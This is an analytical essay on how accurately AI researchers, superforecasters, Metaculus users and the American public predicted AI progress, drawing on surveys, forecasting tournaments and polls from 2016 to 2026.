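Another commenter drew a straight line through the forecasts for the harder question, which had been getting earlier, and found that the predicted date would match the current date in October 2025. Using only forecasts since the start of 2022, the match came on 31 October 2023. Both dates passed without general AI by the question's standard. In July 2026, the forecast shown in Metaculus's list of AGI questions was October 2032, about the same as in March 2023.

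### A late surprise

AlphaGo's win was new to almost everyone when DeepMind announced it. By the time ChatGPT reached the public, developers had spent most of a year with related models, and forecasters had already moved their predicted dates earlier. People who judged progress by the public reaction would have dated the leap to December 2022 and missed the earlier months when those following AI most closely changed their minds.

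Progress also looks faster than it was to people who notice it late. Cowen, the economist who writes Marginal Revolution, had warmed to language models gradually, over three OpenAI models and about three and a half years. Someone who first tried a language model that December saw all of that progress in one evening. To estimate its speed correctly, they would have had to count the years since they last looked, rather than the weeks since ChatGPT's launch. One of the abilities that amazed people, writing a passable school history essay, had arrived roughly when AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected it, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

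The public's late reaction was reasonable. An anonymous commenter on Chris_Leong's post argued that before the release, news about AGI had sounded much like the hype around cryptocurrency scams. Only direct access, the commenter said, let people tell a system that works from one like IBM's Watson. The public's surprise was also better evidence about ChatGPT's usefulness than OpenAI's own tests, which had shown little change. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on the launch, said the staff used the models so much that they forgot how surprising the models could be to outsiders.

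People who concluded from ChatGPT that much better models were coming soon were proved right when GPT-4 appeared in March. But rumours about GPT-4 could have given them a more direct reason to expect this. VentureBeat reported that the rumours were already going round an AI conference in New Orleans in the week ChatGPT was released.

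## How experts' and forecasters' written predictions scored

Like Metaculus users, AI researchers and superforecasters put their expectations in writing before ChatGPT. In 2016 and again in the summer of 2022, hundreds of researchers gave dates for specific achievements. In 2021 and 2022, superforecasters predicted scores on AI benchmarks. Many of the dates they predicted for have passed, so we can check their accuracy without relying on anyone's memory.

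### The researchers of 2016

In 2016 AI Impacts contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 replied. They estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay or beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. They gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do 20 of these tasks within ten years.

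The blogger Scott Alexander graded these predictions in Asterisk in June 2023. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the researchers' median date and six had missed it. His table shows another five arriving within about a year of the date. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90 percent range. They had been confident that AI would beat people at Angry Birds by then, and it had not. Alexander judged their overall view of the pace "just right".

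A count like this favours early arrivals, because many of the median dates were 2026 and a milestone with that date could be early by June 2023 but not yet late. A fairer test uses only the 11 milestones with a median date of 2023 or before. AI had reached five of them. If the group was well calibrated, about half should have been reached by their median dates, so this result supports Alexander's verdict.

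His grades are less certain than the totals suggest. He graded six milestones as arriving early, but in his table for the next survey he marks two of them as not yet reached: transcribing speech as well as a person, and creating a video of a scene from a new angle after seeing one video of it. Neither is among the 11, however.

### The researchers of 2022

AI Impacts repeated the questions between 12 June and 3 August 2022, and 738 researchers answered, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Only about 45 of them had taken part in 2016. This time Alexander found that nine milestones had come earlier than the median date and none had come on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of coming that early.

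Three of the nine had already happened when AI Impacts asked. The program Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet the researchers did not expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. In 2021, programs had learned to group unfamiliar objects into classes and to write simple Python code. The researchers predicted 2025 for both.

Perhaps respondents saw an achievement they knew about on the list and assumed that AI Impacts meant something harder. Alexander therefore looked separately at five milestones that his judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out less than four months after the survey closed. Nobody had reached these at the time of the survey, so respondents had no reason to assume this. They still expected the five to take between four and ten years. The remaining milestone that AI reached early was writing a good history essay, which it did in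 2023 instead of the forecast 2025.

The result is bad, but the score of nine to nothing exaggerates how bad. No milestone could have been late by June 2023, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. The dates to which the researchers gave a 10 percent chance are a better test. If the researchers were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive before those dates, but eight did. Excluding the three that had already happened, at least five of the other 29 arrived before their 10 percent dates within a year. A single product accounted for most of these mistakes, so they were not independent.

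The judges may also have been generous to ChatGPT. One of the five milestones was to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, and OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT gave wrong answers that sounded plausible. A stricter judge might have dated that milestone later.

Alexander also found almost no relation between the tasks the researchers expected AI to master soonest and the ones it did master. The correlation was between 0.1 and 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The researchers expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but by June 2023 it had still not beaten the best players. The weak correlation doesn't depend on how many milestones AI reached.

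### A comfortable distance from the present

Alexander suspects that the same kind of expert did well in 2016 and badly in 2022 because many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task instead of really forecasting. He compares this to Platt's Law, a joke that every forecast puts very powerful AI about 30 years away. A 30-year forecast suggests that the problem is hard but solvable, and most forecasters will have retired before it can be proved wrong.

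Alexander's explanation can be tested because AI Impacts asked the same questions six years apart. Researchers with a firm date in mind should have given the same date both times, unless they had learned something new. If they were instead naming a comfortable number of years, their dates should have moved six years later. The median change was three years, halfway between the two. Some answers fit his explanation exactly. For example, researchers expected AI to give good answers to questions with no definite answer by 2026 in the first survey and by 2032 in the second, ten years away both times. On this reading, the 2016 group was partly lucky that the tasks it expected in five to ten years took about that long.

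But moving a date later can be sensible. By 2022 robots still could not fold laundry as well as the best people, so anyone who had predicted 2021 needed a later date. Researchers also moved their dates for some very hard tasks much earlier. They brought forward winning the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, from 2051 to 2027, and proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal from 2066 to 2037.

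Also, most of the people who answered in 2022 had not answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that went back to some of the original respondents. In those three years, their combined date for human-level machines had moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. If they had simply kept the date a fixed number of years away, it would have moved by only three. So some of the change in these surveys may be noise.

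### What the headline date measures

Newspapers usually quote these surveys' date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10 percent chance by 2030. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs, averages the curves, and takes as its date the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

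AI Impacts also asked a different group of respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two answers should be close, but in 2016 they were 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
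| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Alexander takes the gap as a sign that most respondents had no settled opinion and made one up when asked. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they note that the occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made respondents think of more obstacles. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

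Other changes in wording affected the forecasts. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. They gave other respondents a set of years and asked for the chance by each one, and those answers implied that the 50 percent point was 34 years away.

The figures for December 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The survey's organisers did not publish the results until September 2026, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the number of respondents. Some dates differ by a year or two between sources. For example, Portfolio gives 2059 for tasks in the 2022 survey, and Grace and colleagues give 2136 for occupations in the 2016 one.

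Unlike the milestone dates, the date for high-level machine intelligence doesn't fit the idea that forecasts stay a comfortable distance away. Researchers in 2016 put it 45 years away, but by the end of 2024 the estimate was 18 years. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved 13 years earlier. Over the same period, the dates for the 32 individual tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later. New evidence about what AI could do would probably have moved the task dates more. The large shift may have had more to do with the general mood in the year after ChatGPT.

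People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. Grace and colleagues checked for such bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But only 10 percent of those invited answered in December 2024, and the organisers thought the survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at conferences. It is too early to tell whether 2061 or 2042 was the better forecast.

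### Steinhardt's contest

Predictions of benchmark scores are easier to grade than predictions of milestones, which can require someone to judge, for example, whether an essay is good enough. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters at Hypermind, a forecasting platform, predicted the best benchmark scores as of June 2022. Two of his six questions were about language models. Cotra and Piper describe the results in Planned Obsolescence.

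One question was about MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. GPT-3 had scored 44 percent, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. The forecasters expected 57 percent by June 2022, and the best model got 68.

The other was about MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong high school students. The best model scored about 7 percent when the benchmark came out in January 2021. Its creators wrote that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need new methods as well as bigger models. The forecasters expected a top score of about 13 percent and thought anything above 20 extremely unlikely, but the actual top score was 50 percent.

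This famous miss depended on a single paper, which presented a model called Minerva and appeared on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7 percent, although the paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20. If Steinhardt had set the deadline two days earlier, the forecasters' prediction would have been slightly too high.

The errors in the forecasts for later years are too large for a few days' change in the deadline to matter. The same forecasters expected models to reach 52 percent on MATH by 2025, and a model came within two points of that score three years early. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high. He wasn't sure he would have included 50 percent in his own range, and he thought most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did.

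In mid-2022 he wrote down his own forecasts for July 2023, and they were much better. The result on MATH fell at his 41st percentile, meaning that he had given a 41 percent chance to a lower score, and the result on MMLU fell at his 66th, so both were near the middle of what he expected. He may have learned from the previous year's mistakes, or he may have been lucky, since two results are too few to show that someone is well calibrated.

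### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, gathered a larger group for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They made forecasts, argued with one another and could revise their answers. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

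The institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of how well a model understands long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
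| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did worse. Minerva had appeared in the tournament's first month, so the participants could have known how suddenly a score could rise. But all four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who was wrong about that was likely to be wrong on all four. The results are therefore weaker evidence about forecasting in general than results from four unrelated questions would be.

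The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much and the experts 60 times. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

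Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing changes and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

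The two rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success does not show that anyone could have predicted AI's progress by extending past trends. A trend line through the published scores on MATH would have been nearly flat until Minerva appeared, so a person who relied on it would have missed by more than the forecasters did.

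The tournament also had weaknesses. A reader commenting on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in risks from AI, so they were not typical of their fields. Few people changed their minds, and participants recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast and waiting more than a week for teammates to reply.

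The institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. The organisers had hoped that accuracy about 2024 would help show whose views about AI in 2100 to trust. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. *Introducing LEAP* describes a regular survey of experts that the institute has run since 2025.

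### Billion-dollar training runs

In a 2023 essay, Cotra and Piper asked whether language models had really taken experts by surprise, and answered, "Actually, yes." They cited Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 survey by AI Impacts, and what researchers had said in public and in private. Alexander, writing at about the same time, opened his article by joking that nobody had predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts who had been asked. The two accounts are compatible, because Alexander was praising the 2016 group and was as critical of the 2022 group as Cotra and Piper were.

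They also admitted that they had found nobody in machine learning except Steinhardt who had written down a forecast for MATH or MMLU. When other researchers later said that progress had surprised them, there was no written forecast to check that against.

Cotra predicted a billion-dollar training run by 2025 as an example of how the errors would continue, since the tournament's participants had expected far cheaper runs even in 2030. A reader of the tournament's full report found that the experts had started with much higher figures, which would have been closer if Cotra was right, and lowered them after discussion. The superforecasters had raised theirs slightly.

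Cotra's deadline has passed, but her prediction is hard to score. Even if companies disclosed their costs, the result could depend on whether the figure includes only the final run or also the failed attempts and experiments before it.

Three years before the essay, Cotra had tried to forecast how far off AI was with an explicit model rather than intuition. She estimated how much computing power the human brain uses and how much more it would take to train an AI system of the same power. No existing computer was close to big enough. But computing gets cheaper every year and investors spend more on it, so at some point someone can afford the training. Averaging over her assumptions gave a median date of 2052.

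In 2022 she moved the date to 2040. According to Alexander, this was partly because OpenAI's GPT models had impressed her more than she expected. She had also lowered her standard for what counted as transformative AI and corrected some of the inputs, such as the price of computing. Her explicit model made it possible to see why her forecast had changed, but it still moved by twelve years, almost as much as the forecast in the AI Impacts surveys did after ChatGPT.

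### Metaculus on AI and on everything else

None of these exercises shows whether AI is harder to predict than other subjects. Metaculus allows a comparison because it has a long record and its users forecast many subjects, from elections to chatbots. The forecaster Vasco Grilo collected 1,373 of its resolved yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI.

He compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which uses only how often something has happened before. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* opportunities, the rule gives it a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) the next time. An event that has not happened in eight years therefore gets a one in ten chance of happening in the ninth. Metaculus beat this rule by an average score of 1.25 on questions about all subjects and 0.88 on questions about AI.

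Alexander describes the advantage on AI questions as "only about half as big", but by his own figures it is about 70 percent as big. He acknowledges that Metaculus may also have asked harder questions about AI than about other topics. The site's users were still clearly better than a mechanical rule at predicting AI, though by a smaller margin than on other topics. Most of the questions were about the near future, such as whether Google would release a particular product by April, so the results are little evidence about forecasts of general AI decades ahead.

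### Language early, laundry late

Cotra and Piper noticed that language and programming had advanced faster than researchers predicted in the 2016 survey, while games and robotics had advanced more slowly. A selection from Alexander's tables shows this, with his grades as of June 2023 in the last column.

| Task | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
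| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Beat the best players at the strategy game StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 | Not by June 2023 |
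| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |

The pattern has exceptions. AI reached the poker milestone on time, and it was slightly late on translation and telephone banking by Alexander's strict standard. The biggest error was in mathematics, but it became clear only after he had finished grading. A gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad doesn't prove that AI could have won the Putnam, which is a different contest, but it does make the 2016 estimate of 2051 for the Putnam look about 25 years too late.

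The Angry Birds result may reflect the survey's definition of feasibility more than the state of AI. Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory wanted to. Google showed with Go what a large team could do when a company cared about a game, but no company had a comparable reason to spend a year on Angry Birds. The researchers surveyed may therefore have been right that AI could master it. This explanation is less convincing for folding laundry, because a robot that did it well would have plenty of buyers.

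The 2016 group looks well calibrated as a whole because its errors partly cancel out. It was too cautious about programs that write and too optimistic about machines that handle clothes, so its average record would have misled anyone planning for chatbots or household robots.

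## What the public expected, as surveys measured it

Pollsters have asked Americans what they expect from AI since at least 2017. In the best-known survey, the public expected very capable machines to arrive decades sooner than AI researchers did. Writers who say that AI is progressing faster than the public expected seldom cite such surveys.

### Human-level machines by 2026

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran that survey for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, and published it in 2019. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them between 6 and 14 June 2018. Respondents estimated the chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. Zhang and Dafoe defined it as machines that do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human. They told respondents to ignore tasks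 reserved for people by law or custom, such as serving on a jury.

The median answers were 54 percent by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe also combined the answers using the method AI Impacts had used for its 2016 survey of researchers. The public's combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2026, while the researchers' did so in 2061. Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering were slightly more cautious than the rest, but still much closer to the public than to the researchers.

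Some of the 35-year gap may come from the wording, because the researchers' definition was stricter and covered every task. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe argue that the gap is too large for this to explain. They also cite a July 2017 pilot survey, which they say used the researchers' definition and gave similar results. But the pilot wording they quote is about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is no stricter than their own definition, so the pilot doesn't show how the public would have answered the researchers' question. The computer scientist Toby Walsh found a smaller gap between AI experts, whose median date was 2061, and readers of a news article about AI, whose median date was 2039.

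The public gave an even chance that by the end of 2026 machines would do almost every kind of paid work, including physical work, better than a typical person. The year is nearly over, and nobody has shown such machines. This doesn't necessarily make the forecast a bad one, since the public gave it only even odds. But on this question AI has come later than the public's central expectation, the opposite of what the commentators describe.

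### Before and after ChatGPT

The Sentience Institute, an American non-profit that studies attitudes to animals and AI, ran one of the few surveys that asked the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release. It surveyed 1,232 American adults in late 2021 and another 1,169 in the spring of 2023. The second group expected sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, significantly sooner than the first. In the Institute's supplementary survey that summer, the median respondent expected AI to have "general intelligence" in two years. The median was five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than any person.

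Other pollsters got later dates. In a British poll, Public First (2024) found that 47 percent of adults thought AI could reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 49 percent a year earlier. The corresponding American figures were 55 and 56 percent. Opinion hardly changed in a year when AI systems improved a great deal.

| Who answered | When | What they forecast | Answer |
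|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, pilot survey | July 2017 | AI as intelligent as an average human | 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 |
| American adults | June 2018 | Machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | 50% by 2026 |
| American adults | Summer 2023 | "Human-level AI" | Median of five years, so 2028 |
| American adults | 2024 | AI with a human level of intelligence | 55% of people expect it by the end of the 2030s |
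| British adults | 2024 | The same | 47% of people expect it by the end of the 2030s |

The earliest and latest of these dates are more than ten years apart, and the answers don't move steadily in either direction. How pollsters ask the question seems to affect the answers at least as much as when they ask it.

YouGov has run a longer series, asking Americans about robot intelligence regularly since January 2021, and Our World in Data (2026) publishes the results. The options include that robots are already more intelligent than humans, that they will be in the future and that they never will be. Respondents who expect it in the future don't say when, so the series is of little help with dates.

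### "Faster than you expected"

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters telephoned 1,397 American adults and asked whether AI was developing faster than they had expected. According to Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51 percent said faster, 38 percent said about as fast as expected, and 8 percent said not as fast. Women were more likely than men to say faster (56 percent to 45 percent), but age and education made little difference.

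Quinnipiac University (2026) provides the best direct evidence that the public feels AI is ahead of expectations, but the majority is very small. With a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, the true share could be just under half. Respondents were also recalling what they had expected, and most had probably never put it into words before being asked. The report compares many of its results with a poll from April 2025 but has no earlier figure for this question, so there is no way to tell whether the feeling is growing.

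A larger majority says that AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February 2026, 63 percent of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, 2 percent said too slowly and 16 percent weren't sure. In May, YouGov (2026) found 71 percent saying "too fast". Among the Pew respondents who gave an opinion, 75 percent said "too quickly", so the two polls agree more closely than they seem to.

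Polls that ask whether AI is moving too fast measure how fast people want it to move, not how fast they expected it to move. Someone who expected rapid progress and dreaded it would say "too fast", while someone surprised and delighted by the pace would not. Journalists who cite such a poll as evidence that AI has moved faster than the public expected are misreading it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

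Much more precise forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Each month its members predict numbers and dates that the institute can later check. According to the institute, the experts at launch were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

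The public expected less progress than the experts did in 71 percent of the forecasts from the first three rounds, and more in 21 percent. Most of the examples below come from those rounds, but the dates for software tasks come from a survey in April and May 2026.

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030 | 20% | 12% |
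| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 that comes from drugs AI discovered | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity or cars by 2040 | 63% | 43% |
| People who expect AI to saturate the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030 | 23% | 6% |
| Median date for AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2037 |

The public still expects a lot of change. Generative AI assisted about 4.1 percent of work hours in November 2024, so even the public's forecast implies that the share will more than double. Driverless cars made only 0.27 percent of ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast for that share was 8 percent, lower than the public's.

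Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. The institute compared these groups in pairs on each question and found a statistically significant difference in 7.8 percent of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 5 percent. So experts as a whole differ from the public far more clearly than people who build AI differ from economists.

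The institute drew most of its public group from especially engaged participants in earlier research, then weighted their answers to match the American population. Weighting by age or education can't correct for everything that makes such people unusual. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared a broad American sample with one from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. The groups differed on 82 percent of the questions, and 64 percent of the Prolific group had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the broader sample. Demographic differences explained little of the gaps in attitudes. LEAP recruited its public group differently, but that group may also know more about AI than most Americans do.

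LEAP can also show whether the same people change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that this may help distinguish real changes of opinion from noise. In the summer of 2025 and again the following spring, members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. If AI surprised the public during those months, the surprise hardly changed their long-run expectations.

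### Forecasts that events have tested

Some LEAP forecasts already look too low. In April and May 2026, the institute asked about METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. The longest horizon at an 80 percent success rate was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from the experts and 3.5 from the superforecasters.

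On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven months of the year remained. The public's median forecast was already too low, but only by six minutes, while the experts' and superforecasters' medians were still slightly above the result. Because the three medians were so close, this is only weak evidence that the public underestimates AI progress more than the other two groups do.

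The public's forecasts for later years are harder to reconcile with recent progress. Its median answers imply that the horizon would double from 1.5 to 3 hours in about eight months, then take roughly another ten years to reach eight hours. At the earlier pace, going from three hours to eight would take less than a year. The experts' medians imply a much milder slowdown. Each median comes from a separate question, so it's possible that no individual predicted both figures, but the public as a group seems to expect rapid progress to end almost at once.

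In a late 2025 survey, experts' median forecast for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

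The problems on this benchmark change over time, so later models could score lower on a harder set. The institute's question will nonetheless resolve at 33 percent or higher. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and three different problems between them. The experts' forecast amounted to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. That is a real miss, but with so few problems, a handful of unusually easy or difficult ones could change the score a great deal.

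The FrontierMath forecasts may turn out to be worse. Only 23 percent of the experts and 6 percent of the public expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030, yet Epoch declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026. Unless the panel's question sets a stricter standard, most of the experts and nearly all of the public expected this at least four years too late.

### A question that people misread

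The panel's most quoted result was wrong as first published. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. In late 2025 the blogger titotal pointed out that the institute had actually described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the closest match to what had happened.

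The two questions can have quite different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20 percent to choose it if progress isn't. Her best estimate of the share choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent.

The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. Nobody knows how many others misread it or how many members of the public understood it.

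The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question by arguing that a prediction about the panel can be scored in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about how fast AI moved. It added that the error concerned one question and had no large effect on its main findings. That seems right for forecasts such as the share of work hours, which don't depend on what the panel will say. But asking people directly what they believe and then adding a question that can be scored, as titotal suggested, would have avoided the confusion.

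Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed substantial progress. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Anyone who expected less had no scenario to choose, so the results may make the panel look more optimistic than it was.

### Why early dates and small changes go together

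Americans seem to expect human-level AI within years, yet they also expect AI to assist only a tenth of work hours in 2030. These forecasts are compatible, since firms may be slow to adopt AI that already exists. But the public also doesn't expect AI to do eight-hour software tasks reliably until 2037. Slow adoption can't explain that forecast, which is about what AI can do.

People may mean something less demanding by "human-level AI" than researchers do. The Sentience Institute's respondents expected "general intelligence" three years before human-level AI, although researchers often use the terms for roughly the same thing. The respondents also expected superintelligence no later than human-level AI. YouGov (2026) found that 48 percent of American adults under 45 thought AI was already about as good as humans, or better, at reasoning and thinking. They might see human-level AI in a few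 years as a small step from what they already use.

Most people have also had little reason to work out a date. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53 percent said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. A Pew researcher told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI is not "very front of mind" for the public and that around a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some questions. The Sentience Institute began its question about sentient AI with "If you had to guess", which invites a round number such as five years. Similarly, people asked for a probability may say about 50 percent when they mean "I don't know". But this can't explain all of Zhang and Dafoe's results, because their respondents gave clearly higher chances for later dates.

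More concrete questions give people less room to guess. When YouGov asked Americans which of 30 tasks AI would do better than human professionals within a decade, translation ranked highest, at only 55 percent. Beating a professional is harder than beating a typical person, but the result still suggests that most Americans don't confidently expect machines to do nearly everything within ten years. Many LEAP questions concern quantities with a known current value, such as 4.1 percent of work hours. People may start from that value and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring.

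### When AI is faster than the public expects

The claim that AI progress is faster than the public expects is well supported when someone recorded the public's forecast of a particular result and the result came sooner. The time horizon for 2026 barely meets that standard, and FrontierMath probably meets it too. The 10 percent forecast for work hours does not yet count as evidence, even if it looks low to experts, because the experts' higher figure is also a forecast.

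In surveys, however, the public did not generally expect human-level AI to be far off. Cowen wrote in January 2023 that AI was improving faster than most humans realized, and he may have been right that few people knew what the latest models could do. But a few months later, the median American in the Sentience Institute's survey expected human-level AI within five years.

The surveys contain almost no evidence of what the public expected before the two events that started the argument, AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol and the release of ChatGPT. The earliest survey began more than a year after AlphaGo's win, and none of the forecasts above that were made before November 2022 covered when people would be able to hold a useful conversation with a computer. The claim that either event came sooner than the public expected is therefore an assumption, even if it is a likely one.

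## What a surprise tells us about the future

Suppose AlphaGo and ChatGPT both arrived sooner than nearly everyone expected. To conclude that the next advances will also beat expectations, we would have to assume that the earlier forecasts were bad rather than unlucky, and that people have not corrected their forecasts since.

### How many early arrivals to expect

Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters consider 32 milestones, the number in the AI Impacts surveys, and for each one name an early date by which it has only a 10 percent chance of arriving. If the milestones are independent, the chance that at least one arrives by its early date is 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97 percent. On average about three will, and newspapers could truthfully report that experts had thought each one unlikely to arrive so soon.

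We therefore learn almost nothing about the forecasters from a single early arrival if we pick it out afterwards. Suppose their forecasts were too late, and each milestone really had a 30 percent chance of beating its early date instead of 10 percent. At least one early arrival would then be practically certain, but the chance would be 97 percent even if the forecasts were right. Someone who chose a single milestone in advance would learn much more. Its early arrival would be three times as likely if the forecasts were too late, so it should triple the odds that they were. People who argue from AlphaGo or ChatGPT have mostly chosen their example after the event.

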